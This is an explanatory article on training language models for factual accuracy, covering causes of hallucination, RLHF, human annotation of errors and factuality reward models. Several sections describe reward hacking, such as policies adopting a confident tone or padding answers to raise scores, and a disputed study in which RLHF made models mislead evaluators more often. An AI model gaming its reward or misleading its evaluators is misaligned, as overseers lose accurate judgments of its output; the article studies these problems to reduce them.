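# Training language models for factual accuracy with reward models, compared with retrieval

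## Factual errors in language models and two ways of reducing them

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights until it predicts a very large body of text well. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant that answers questions. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model can recall from its weights without reading any document. Models sometimes produce *hallucinations*, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact.

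In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The two main ways developers can reduce factual errors are training the model to score higher on factual accuracy and giving it documents to read when it answers. How well either method works depends on why the model made the error.

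### Where the falsehoods come from

Bad training text is the obvious cause. The web is full of errors, and models repeat them. But clean text would not solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that next-word training tends to produce falsehoods even from an error-free corpus. Their proof turns the text generator into a classifier. Divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E, then make a test from equal parts of corpus text and randomly drawn errors. The language model can sit this test: count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The result is

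err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that falls in E, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong, and |V|/|E| is the size of V relative to E. δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the probability that those texts have in the corpus. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining pushes it towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each right date has 364 wrong ones. No classifier can pick out the birthday of someone the corpus never mentions, so err_iiv is large, and err is therefore large too.

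For arbitrary facts of this kind, the bound is simpler. A pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because of an estimator due to Alan Turing, which implies that when many items in a sample turn up only once, many more have probably not turned up at all. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". The full theorem in the 2025 preprint also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a corpus of N examples, which is about 12 percentage points at a million examples and half a point at a billion, so the bound is weak for small corpora. It also doesn't predict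 errors on national capitals, which every corpus repeats many times and which models rarely get wrong.

All this applies to models that have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict text very poorly. Post-training can therefore correct many of these errors, but it often encourages guessing instead, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

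Measurements on real models also show that they are less accurate on rare facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention the entities in a question and its answer, and found that accuracy rises with the count. It estimated that models of that time would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the pretraining data. Models have since grown a great deal, but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe persistent failures on low-frequency, specialised, cultural and time-bound knowledge.

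The strongest models now appear to have stored most rare facts in their weights, at least those from Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the source passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question placed there. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they did not reason before answering.

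Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because success on either of two tasks proves storage while failure on any one of four questions disproves recall. The comparison between popular and obscure pages is harder to explain away:

| Gemini-3-Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

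In models built for reasoning, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5–20% of those not stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that further gains will come from making better use of what models already store, and they name post-training as one way to do this. However, they deliberately excluded facts that change over time, and the facts they tested were fairly prominent, so their conclusion may not hold for obscure facts such as a date printed once in a local obituary.

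Language models also make errors about facts that change. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of wrong answer to a question such as who holds an office. The model may name someone who held it when the training data ended, or it may invent an answer by naming someone who never held it. Sometimes the weights also contain the newer fact, but the model gives the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied such conflicts in four open-weight models and found that putting a date in the prompt led the models to give the newer fact in 61–81% of them. No prompt can make a model recall a change that happened after its training data ended. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), larger Qwen models agreed with current search results more often than smaller ones did, and with the benchmarks' outdated answer keys less often, so a model can lose marks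 for being up to date.

Some false answers don't involve stored facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

### Factuality and faithfulness

*Factuality* means that a statement agrees with the world, as judged against reliable sources. *Faithfulness* means that it agrees with the documents the model was given, even if those documents are wrong.

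*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates faithfulness with an article that correctly reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine would be unfaithful. If the article itself wrongly said "rejected", a model that repeated the error would be faithful to the article but give a false answer. A model that ignored the article and answered "approved" from parametric knowledge would be correct, though unfaithful. An automatic check that compares answers only with the article would pass the false answer and fail the correct one.

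Such conflicts are a practical concern whenever a model works from supplied text, as *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) notes, because the text may contradict what the model learned in training. Papers classify and count hallucinations differently, so two papers can report different hallucination rates for the same answers. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treat "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination" as the two main types, while an older division separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt or source, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the world. For *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, annotators labelled a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty as an error and not as a hallucination, since the model had not presented it as fact.

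### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write down what makes an answer good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a model against a score, grew out of this difference and uses these comparisons in three steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the pretrained model to imitate them. The result is the starting model.
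2. **Reward model.** The starting model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. Developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a single number. For a pair in which people preferred answer a to answer b, the training loss is −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the number and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that people prefer a.
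3. **Optimisation.** The model in training, now called the *policy*, answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

The third step has a brake built in. Its objective is to maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model:

maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

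- x is a prompt from the training set, and y is an answer that the policy produces for it.
- π is the policy, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer.
- r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x.
- E is the average over prompts and over the policy's answers to them.
- π₀ is the starting model, which stays fixed.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the same prompts and answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the starting model found improbable.
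- β is a positive number that developers choose. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a small one lets it chase the reward.

The KL penalty is used because the reward only approximates the quality that people care about. *Reward hacking* means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. For instance, if the people who ranked the answers tended to prefer confident, detailed prose, a policy could earn more by sounding surer without being right more often. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in that direction, but it also limits real improvements, because it measures only the policy's distance from the model it started as.

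Nothing in the procedure requires the reward to come from general human preference. Put a score for factual accuracy in place of r and the same machinery trains for factuality. The objective also shows what to expect from that. With no limit on what the network can represent, the best policy for a given prompt is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

so training reweights answers that the starting model could already give. Suppose that for some question the starting model gives the right answer 20% of the time, a wrong one 70%, and "I don't know" 10%. Let the rewards be 1, −1 and 0, with β at 0.5. The best policy gives the right answer 88% of the time. Now suppose that the right answer starts at one in a million, the wrong one at 90%, and "I don't know" again at 10%. The same reward lifts "I don't know" to 45% and leaves the right answer at about three in a hundred thousand. Real training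 falls short of this ideal, since the policy has to carry what it learned over to questions that nobody scored. Still, the arithmetic fits the record. Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and those are cases where the correct version is usually plentiful in the training text too.

### Retrieval, and how it differs from a reward

Retrieval changes the model's input without changing its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component searches a fixed collection or the web for passages relevant to the question, and the system adds them to the model's input before it answers. This is called *open-book* answering, as opposed to *closed-book* answering from parametric knowledge alone. A passage can supply a fact that the pretraining data mentioned once or never, or one that has changed since training, and the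 reader can check the answer against it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on how often the pretraining data mentioned a fact. Retrieval does not help a model count letters, and the model may still guess if the search finds nothing useful.

A reward changes which answer a model gives from among those to which its weights already assign appreciable probability, while retrieval changes what the model can read. A reward can therefore help when a model has stored the current office-holder's name but gives a predecessor's, or when it has stored an obscure fact but fails to produce it. If the fact is missing from the weights, the best a reward can usually do is teach the model to say less. Developers could try to train the model on the missing facts, but Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which fine-tuning on new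 information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

Developers can combine the two methods. They can train a model that has a search tool and reward it for answers that its sources support. They can also use retrieval to compute the reward itself. During training, an automatic checker looks up evidence for each claim in an answer and scores the answer by what it finds. The finished model then answers closed-book, so the evidence has shaped its weights but isn't available to the model or its user when a question comes in.

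## Collecting human judgments of factual accuracy

Before developers can train a reward model for factual accuracy, people have to judge some answers. The developers must decide what to ask these annotators, how much text each judgment covers, and what evidence the annotators can consult.

### What to ask

The simplest choice is to reuse the overall preferences collected for ordinary RLHF, which assumes that people rate answers lower when they contain false claims. Developers can also ask annotators to rate accuracy separately or to mark each error.

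Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how far overall scores reflect accuracy. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. A second group checked the same texts for ten types of error, including factual errors, refusals, repetition and inconsistency with the prompt. Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the errors:

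score ≈ b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the predicted score of a text without errors, eₖ records whether the second group found error type k, and wₖ is the number of points a text loses for it. They used a Lasso regression, which sets weak weights to zero and left six of the ten nonzero. Refusals lowered a text's score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. A policy trained on scores like these would tend to score higher for a wrong guess than for a refusal, which is the same incentive Kalai and colleagues criticise in benchmarks.

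The regression can't show why the weight on factual errors is low. The people giving overall scores may not have minded false claims much, or they may have missed them, since nobody told them to look anything up. The second group's error marks were also unreliable, and noise in a predictor pulls its regression weight towards zero. The reason hardly matters for training, because a reward model fitted to these scores will penalize false claims only slightly in any case.

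Asking about accuracy separately helps, but other impressions still affect the answer. Hosking and colleagues paired some prompts with texts that a model had written for different prompts. The instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request, so they should have marked these texts as irrelevant but no less accurate. Instead, they marked more factual errors in them. Annotators also agreed with each other least about factual errors. Gwet's AC1, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals.

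People who looked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that reflected the errors more closely. A developer who needs both kinds of judgment can therefore make the preferences somewhat more sensitive to accuracy by asking about errors first.

### Answer, sentence or claim

A single label on a long answer doesn't show where the error is. Asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, one small model generated the answer that Robert Borden held the office from 1911 to 1920 and that Arthur Meighen was the ninth prime minister, from 1920 to 1926. But Meighen left office in December 1921 and returned for about three months in 1926. Raters giving the whole answer one label would mark everything in it wrong. Labeling each sentence would let them mark the one about Borden correct. Labeling *atomic claims*, statements short enough to check as single facts, would also let them mark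 correct the claims that Meighen was the ninth prime minister and took office in 1920, so they would mark only the end date wrong.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark errors at three scales in a model's answers to ambiguous factual questions from the ASQA dataset. For each question, annotators saw some Wikipedia passages, a reference answer written by a person, and one answer from the model. They highlighted the shortest stretch of text containing each error, chose its type, and then wrote a corrected answer. For a false statement, they also had to give the number of the passage sentence that contradicted it.

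Two annotators independently labelled each of 300 sampled answers. They often disagreed about where an error started and ended, but agreed fairly well on whether a given piece of text contained one. Wu and colleagues chose the size of each unit of text based on this pattern of agreement, and trained a separate reward model on each kind of label.

| Kind of error | Unit | Agreement | Training labels |
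|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 83% | 7,379 with an error, 8,059 without |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 1,600 with an error, 3,411 without |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 6,821 pairs of answers |

These percentages include agreement by chance. If about a third of sentences contain a factual error, as in the training labels, 92% agreement corresponds to roughly 0.86 on the measure that Hosking and colleagues used. That is well above their 0.64, but the two projects differed in texts, units, evidence and annotators, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the smaller unit.

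Marking errors also cost no more than collecting preferences. Annotators spent about six minutes on each question and earned about $1.65, or $16.50 an hour. At that rate, the 3,353 labelled answers cost about $5,500, not counting screening and repeat labels. The same annotators took about as long to compare four answers to a question in pairs, but agreed with each other less than when marking errors. This work yielded 14,981 usable comparisons. Writing a full reference answer takes about 15 minutes.

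The instructions told annotators to mark irrelevant text as irrelevant without checking whether it was true. Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence made up 76% of all marked errors, so annotators never fact-checked much of what the model wrote.

### What evidence to provide

The passages let annotators check statements quickly, but they also changed what the labels measured. Wu and colleagues told annotators to rely strictly on the passages, and they put statements the passages contradicted in the same class as statements the passages didn't mention. Their labels therefore measure faithfulness to the passages, and measure factuality only as far as the passages are correct and complete. A developer who used such labels to train a closed-book model would penalize it for true statements that the passages left out.

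Letting annotators search for themselves avoids this problem, if they do search. Hosking and colleagues told the people marking errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 for each pair of texts, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so that worker spent under three minutes checking two texts for up to ten types of error. Few people could have looked up many claims in that time.

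A language model can search for evidence on annotators' behalf, but it may also pass on its mistakes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared retrieved passages with a model's written explanations as aids to fact-checking, and found that people trusted incorrect explanations too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters relied too heavily on an assistant when they saw its verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning, but not when they saw only its evidence or only its search results. However, raters who saw only search results did no better than unaided raters, even on items the assistant had judged correctly, so they may have ignored the results. The safest way to use an assistant seems to be to show annotators the relevant evidence but hide the model's verdict.

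### Errors that people miss

Confident wording makes false claims harder to catch. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in different styles, and gathered crowdworkers' judgments on 1,500 texts. They checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of texts in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found factual errors, excluding refusals.

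| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in the opposite order from the researchers. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught at most about 57% of the faulty cautious texts, 21% of the ordinary ones and 9% of the assertive ones. The researchers' figures are rough. Their sample had about 60 texts for each of five styles, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Chance could explain the gap between the two groups on the cautious texts too, but the gaps of about 16 and 22 points on the ordinary and assertive texts are much too large to be chance. Cautious texts were also shorter, which gave the models fewer opportunities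 to be wrong.

Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), so training on these scores could reward a confident tone. Llama 2 13B, an RLHF-trained model, was more assertive than another company's model at the same quality score, but the two models differed in too many ways for this to be strong evidence.

Training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators with three minutes per question accepted 41% of a model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the reward model never saw the story that the questions were about, and that the policy saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable.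 When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and let it reason first, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation, but their work suggests that the original experiment mostly shows what happens when the reward model has no evidence to judge answers by.

Developers can measure whether people miss some errors more often than others and build this into the reward. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) did so in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* for models that answer questions about images. They had five people judge each item within 20 seconds and sorted the false claims by how many people caught them and how long they took. Their 2,728 items consist of 1,114 obvious hallucinations, 715 elusive ones and 899 items without a hallucination. For one picture of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% of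 people rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

The reward for a correct answer is 1. The reward for a wrong answer is

−(λ/p) · (1 − a)

where a is the share of people who judged the item correctly, p is the share of training items for which this figure exists, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training program raises λ when the model makes too many errors on hard-to-check items and lowers it when the model makes few. At the start λ/p is 0.5, so a wrong answer costs 0.4 on the item about the wooden boat and 0.1 on the item about the sky.

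Across three models, this reward raised accuracy on the elusive items by 6 to 10 percentage points over reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy alone. Simpler versions of the reward, with a fixed penalty, gave slightly higher overall accuracy for two of the models. Pang and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the errors that remained. They prompted one of the models to describe images boldly and collected 100 false sentences from each version. Ten people, who did not know which version had written each sentence, caught 70% of the false sentences from the original model, 60% from the version trained for accuracy alone, and 77% from the version trained with the new reward.

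This concerns images and may not carry over to text. A person checking a description of a picture has all the evidence in view, but a person checking a birthday has to find a source, so their difficulty scores would depend partly on how well they search. The weights are also set per question, so the model receives the same penalty for every wrong answer to a question, even if some wrong answers are more convincing than others.

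### What a model learns from faulty labels

Suppose annotators judge 100 claims, 20 of which are false. They miss 30% of the false claims and wrongly flag 5% of the true ones.

| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| True claims | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The error rate estimated from the labels is 18%, close to the real 20%, but ten of the 100 labels are wrong. Four of the 18 flagged claims are true, and six of the 82 passed claims are false.

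A reward model trained on these labels learns to predict whether an annotator would flag a claim. If the mistakes are random, and the available information gives a claim a probability q of being false, the right prediction is

P(flag) = 0.70q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.65q

P(flag) still rises with q, the probability that a claim is false, so the reward model still ranks likelier claims above less likely ones. But the labels shrink the difference in P(flag) between a certainly true claim and a certainly false one from 1 to 0.65, so the model needs more examples to learn it. They also shift the threshold. A classifier that flags claims when P(flag) exceeds one half would flag only those with q above about 69%, so it would pass a claim with a 65% chance of being false.

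Mistakes that depend on wording are more harmful. Suppose half of the claims sound confident and half sound cautious, each half contains ten false claims, and annotators make as many mistakes in total as before.

| | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | All claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 confident claims | 5 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 10% |
| 50 cautious claims | 9 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 26% |

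The reward model now learns that caution is a sign of error, although the cautious and confident halves are equally accurate. Suppose the reward for a claim is the predicted probability that annotators would pass it. The policy starts with an average reward of 0.82. If it rewrites every cautious claim in a confident tone without changing any facts, its average rises to 0.90. To get the same gain through accuracy, with its original mix of tones, it would have to cut its false claims from 20% to about 8%. More labels of the same kind would only make the reward model learn this bias more precisely.

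Voting has a similar limitation. If three annotators make independent, random mistakes, a majority vote reduces the missed errors in the first table from 6 to about 4.3 and the false alarms from 4 to about 0.6. But if each annotator misses half of the confident false claims, a majority vote still misses half of them.

### Getting better labels

The usual reply to these findings is that the crowdworkers were hurried, and that evidence, time and expertise improve the labels. Wu and colleagues' project offers some support for this. They reviewed about 70 attempts at a five-question screening test, kept 15 annotators, gave them passages and feedback, and paid for six minutes of work on each question. Hosking and colleagues likewise recommend using trained and well-rewarded annotators, or carefully combining the judgments of several annotators. However, high agreement does not prove that labels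 are accurate, because two people can miss the same error.

Developers can measure annotators' accuracy by mixing in claims already known to be true or false. Ordinary attention checks are not a substitute. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, annotators gave the lower score to texts written for the wrong prompt over 97% of the time, but crowdworkers in the second experiment still missed most factual errors. Developers can also use the known claims to correct the measured error rate. In the example, subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from the 18% of claims flagged and dividing by 0.65 gives the real error rate of 20%. This corrects the average but doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

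A single label is enough for a short answer that contains one fact. For longer answers, annotators should judge each sentence or atomic claim, with separate labels for "contradicted by the evidence" and "not found in the evidence". Someone can then search for more evidence on the claims that were not found before they are counted as false. Rewriting each claim in plain, neutral words before annotators see it might also reduce the effect of confident wording, though Hosking and colleagues did not test this.

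Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to send them the claims that ordinary annotators are most likely to have misjudged. In the example with confident and cautious wording, annotators passed 45 confident claims, five of which were false, and 37 cautious claims, one of which was false. An expert who rechecked only the confident claims that had passed would find five of the six missed errors.

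## Training and testing a reward model for factuality

Developers can turn accuracy labels into a reward by training a network on pairs of answers to score the more accurate one higher, or by training a classifier to label each sentence or claim and then combining its labels.

### Learning from pairs

The pairwise loss used in RLHF comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b at

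P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Suppose a reward model scores an accurate answer at 1.2 and an inaccurate one at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability P that people prefer the accurate answer is about 0.69, and the loss is −log P, or about 0.37. With the scores swapped, P would be about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in scores has magnitude 1 − P, so it is more than twice as large when the pair is ranked incorrectly (0.69) as when it is ranked correctly (0.31).

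Only differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 doesn't mean that an answer is true. If both answers to a question are false, one of them still gets a higher score. The label also applies to the whole answer, so training can reward a false claim that appears with four true ones.

Long answers make overall preferences hard to predict. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on overall preferences, and it picked the answer that annotators preferred only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model trained with the same loss on completeness alone reached 70.9%.

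### Labelling each sentence

For factual errors, Wu and colleagues used a classifier instead. It is given the question, the Wikipedia passages and the answer, with a separator token before each sentence of the answer. At each separator, it predicts whether the next sentence contains an incorrect or unverifiable fact. The sentence gets a reward of −1 if it does and +1 otherwise. A second classifier does the same for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence in parts of sentences, but isn't given the passages. Annotators didn't fact-check text they marked as irrelevant, so Wu and colleagues excluded sentences with only that mark from the fact classifier's training.

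The policy's reward combines all three models:

reward = 0.3 · (relevance labels) + 0.5 · (fact labels) + 0.3 · (completeness score) − KL penalty

Each label's reward is applied at the last token of the text it covers, so the reinforcement learning algorithm can attribute the reward to a specific sentence. In one illustration, an answer about boiling water at high altitude has a false sentence (the water takes longer to boil) followed by a true one (it boils at a lower temperature). The false sentence receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the true one 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, with another 0.3 for completeness. The preference model gives the whole answer a single reward of −0.35.

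The fact classifier labelled 77.8% of held-out sentences correctly. That is only about 10 points above what a classifier that passed every sentence would score on a similar set, because about 68% of the training sentences had no error. It did better on the most important errors, which were those in direct answers to the question. These made up more than 80% of the factual errors that annotators found, and the classifier caught more than 80% of them. Its mistakes were often on sentences that reworded a passage instead of copying it.

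Wu and colleagues then trained T5-large, a small language model by current standards, in four ways:

| Training | Sentences passed by the fact classifier | Parts of sentences passed by the relevance classifier | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 written answers | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.05 |
| All 3,853 written answers | 75.6% | 50.8% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 written answers, then the preference reward | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.10 |
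| 1,000 written answers, then the three rewards | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.14 |

The last policy was trained against the same models that produced these scores, so the table overstates its performance. However, annotators who checked answers to 200 test questions also found the fewest factual errors in its answers. They judged its answers more complete than the preference-trained policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, they preferred it in 30.5% of cases and the other policy in 24.5%. With only 200 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance.

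Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer and raised the share of sentences that passed the fact classifier from 76% to 86%, because the policy took more material from the passages. Removing the relevance reward made answers 76% longer, and the policy copied large parts of the passages. Removing the fact reward lowered the share of sentences that passed to 64%, below the starting model's 73.5% on the same questions.

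Summing the labels encourages this kind of padding. If a sentence scores 0.5 when it passes and -0.5 when it fails, adding it raises the expected reward whenever it is more likely to pass than fail. Averaging the labels removes that incentive, but then a policy can get a perfect score with one safe sentence.

### Reward models that lack the facts

Wu and colleagues' fact classifier received the relevant passages as input. A typical preference reward model receives only the question and the answer, so it has to rely on its parametric knowledge.

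Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what happens when a model lacks that knowledge. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, to classify answers as correct or incorrect, and called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it. In one training set, all the answers to unfamiliar questions were correct, and in another, all were false. In both sets, half the answers to familiar questions were correct and half were false. As new questions became less familiar, the classifier trained on the first set increasingly predicted "correct" and the one trained on the second set "incorrect", regardless of the answer. A network that can't distinguish correct from false answers to unfamiliar questions can still reduce its loss by learning how often such answers are correct. Kang and colleagues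 call the resulting prediction a "blind guess".

A reward model trained on pairs of answers can use style to predict better than chance which one people prefer. Suppose the accurate answer is also the longer one in 65% of training pairs. For a pair whose facts the reward model hasn't learned, it minimizes its loss by predicting a 65% chance that people prefer the longer answer, which means scoring that answer log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, points higher. The policy can then gain about 0.62 points on every such question by writing a longer answer. Formatting or a confident tone can have the same effect if they are more common in the preferred answers.

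*OpenReward* (2025) makes a similar argument for adding search to reward models, which might otherwise judge long answers by their fluency, structure and verbosity. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found signs of this problem in published training methods. It tested whether each method's reward preferred answers from the model trained with that method. Only the FactAlign and FactGRPO rewards did, and FactGRPO's did so only because the other models' answers failed its format check. FLAME's reward ranked the base model's answers above those of FLAME's own model. The paper concludes that such rewards credit length, format or brevity instead of the factuality that benchmarks measure. Missing knowledge can't be the only cause, though, since some of these rewards are based on retrieved evidence.

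### Giving the reward model evidence

One remedy is to give the reward model the facts it lacks. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) did this for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They had built their reward model from a fine-tuned LLaVA, and in early runs it sometimes missed hallucinations because it misread images too.

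In Factually Augmented RLHF, the reward model also receives text about the image, either five captions or, for one set of questions, three written explanations of the right answer. It receives this text both when it learns from human comparisons and when it scores the policy's answers, but the policy is not given it. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000, telling annotators to prioritize avoiding hallucination over helpfulness. They also penalized length and answers that contradicted a known answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question.

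| Training of the 7B policy | Reward model | General quality (LLaVA-Bench) | Freedom from hallucination (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | None | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Factually Augmented RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF raised general quality but not the hallucination score, even with a larger reward model. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

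The improvement from 1.8 to 2.1 is encouraging but hard to interpret. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and Sun and colleagues note that short or evasive answers can score well on it. They also didn't test the captions separately from the two penalties, so the length penalty might account for some of the gain. They report a 60% improvement on this benchmark in their abstract, apparently over the original LLaVA, which scored 1.3. Better demonstrations account for 0.5 of that 0.8-point rise.

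Captions, like the passages that Wu and colleagues gave their annotators, can omit true details, and the reward model may then penalize a response for including them. For text, a person or an automatic checker also has to find the right documents first.

### Making the reward model conservative

Developers can influence which way a reward model errs even when it has no evidence to check claims against. Kang and colleagues argue that overly high scores do more harm than overly low ones. A policy learns to invent prizes if the reward model accepts an invented one in a biography, whereas rejecting a real but obscure prize only teaches the policy to leave it out.

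Their *conservative* reward model gives low scores to claims on topics it knows little about. They built it in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies or summarise the plots of books and films.
2. They had it write answers to a set of training prompts.
3. They labelled the answers with FActScore, an automatic checker that counts true and false facts using retrieved text. A true fact earned 2 points and a false one cost 3.
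4. They trained another copy of Llama 2 7B on these labels as the reward model.

The conservative reward model and the model that wrote its training answers started from the same weights, so the same topics were unfamiliar to both. Answers on those topics contained many errors and got low labels, so the reward model learned to predict low rewards by default on unfamiliar topics. For comparison, Kang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on answers that GPT-3.5 wrote to the same prompts. GPT-3.5 could correctly answer some questions on topics unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, so some of those answers got high labels. When both reward models scored new answers from the starting policy, the standard one greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar topics and the conservative one didn't.

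| Share of facts that were true | Starting policy | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

Under this scoring, a fact is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true, since 2 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4. The policy trained with the conservative model stated about as many true facts as the policy trained with the standard model, but far fewer false ones, so it didn't improve just by saying less. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the starting policy described a small yellow dog and his owner. After training with the conservative model, it described a series of short films with puppets, which is wrong only about the format.

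Conservatism may not explain the whole difference. The conservative model learned from answers much like the ones it later had to score, while the standard model learned from answers by another company's model, which had a different style. This difference in training data alone could have made the conservative model more accurate. FActScore was also used for both the training labels and the final evaluation, so any false claims it accepted would have counted as improvements.

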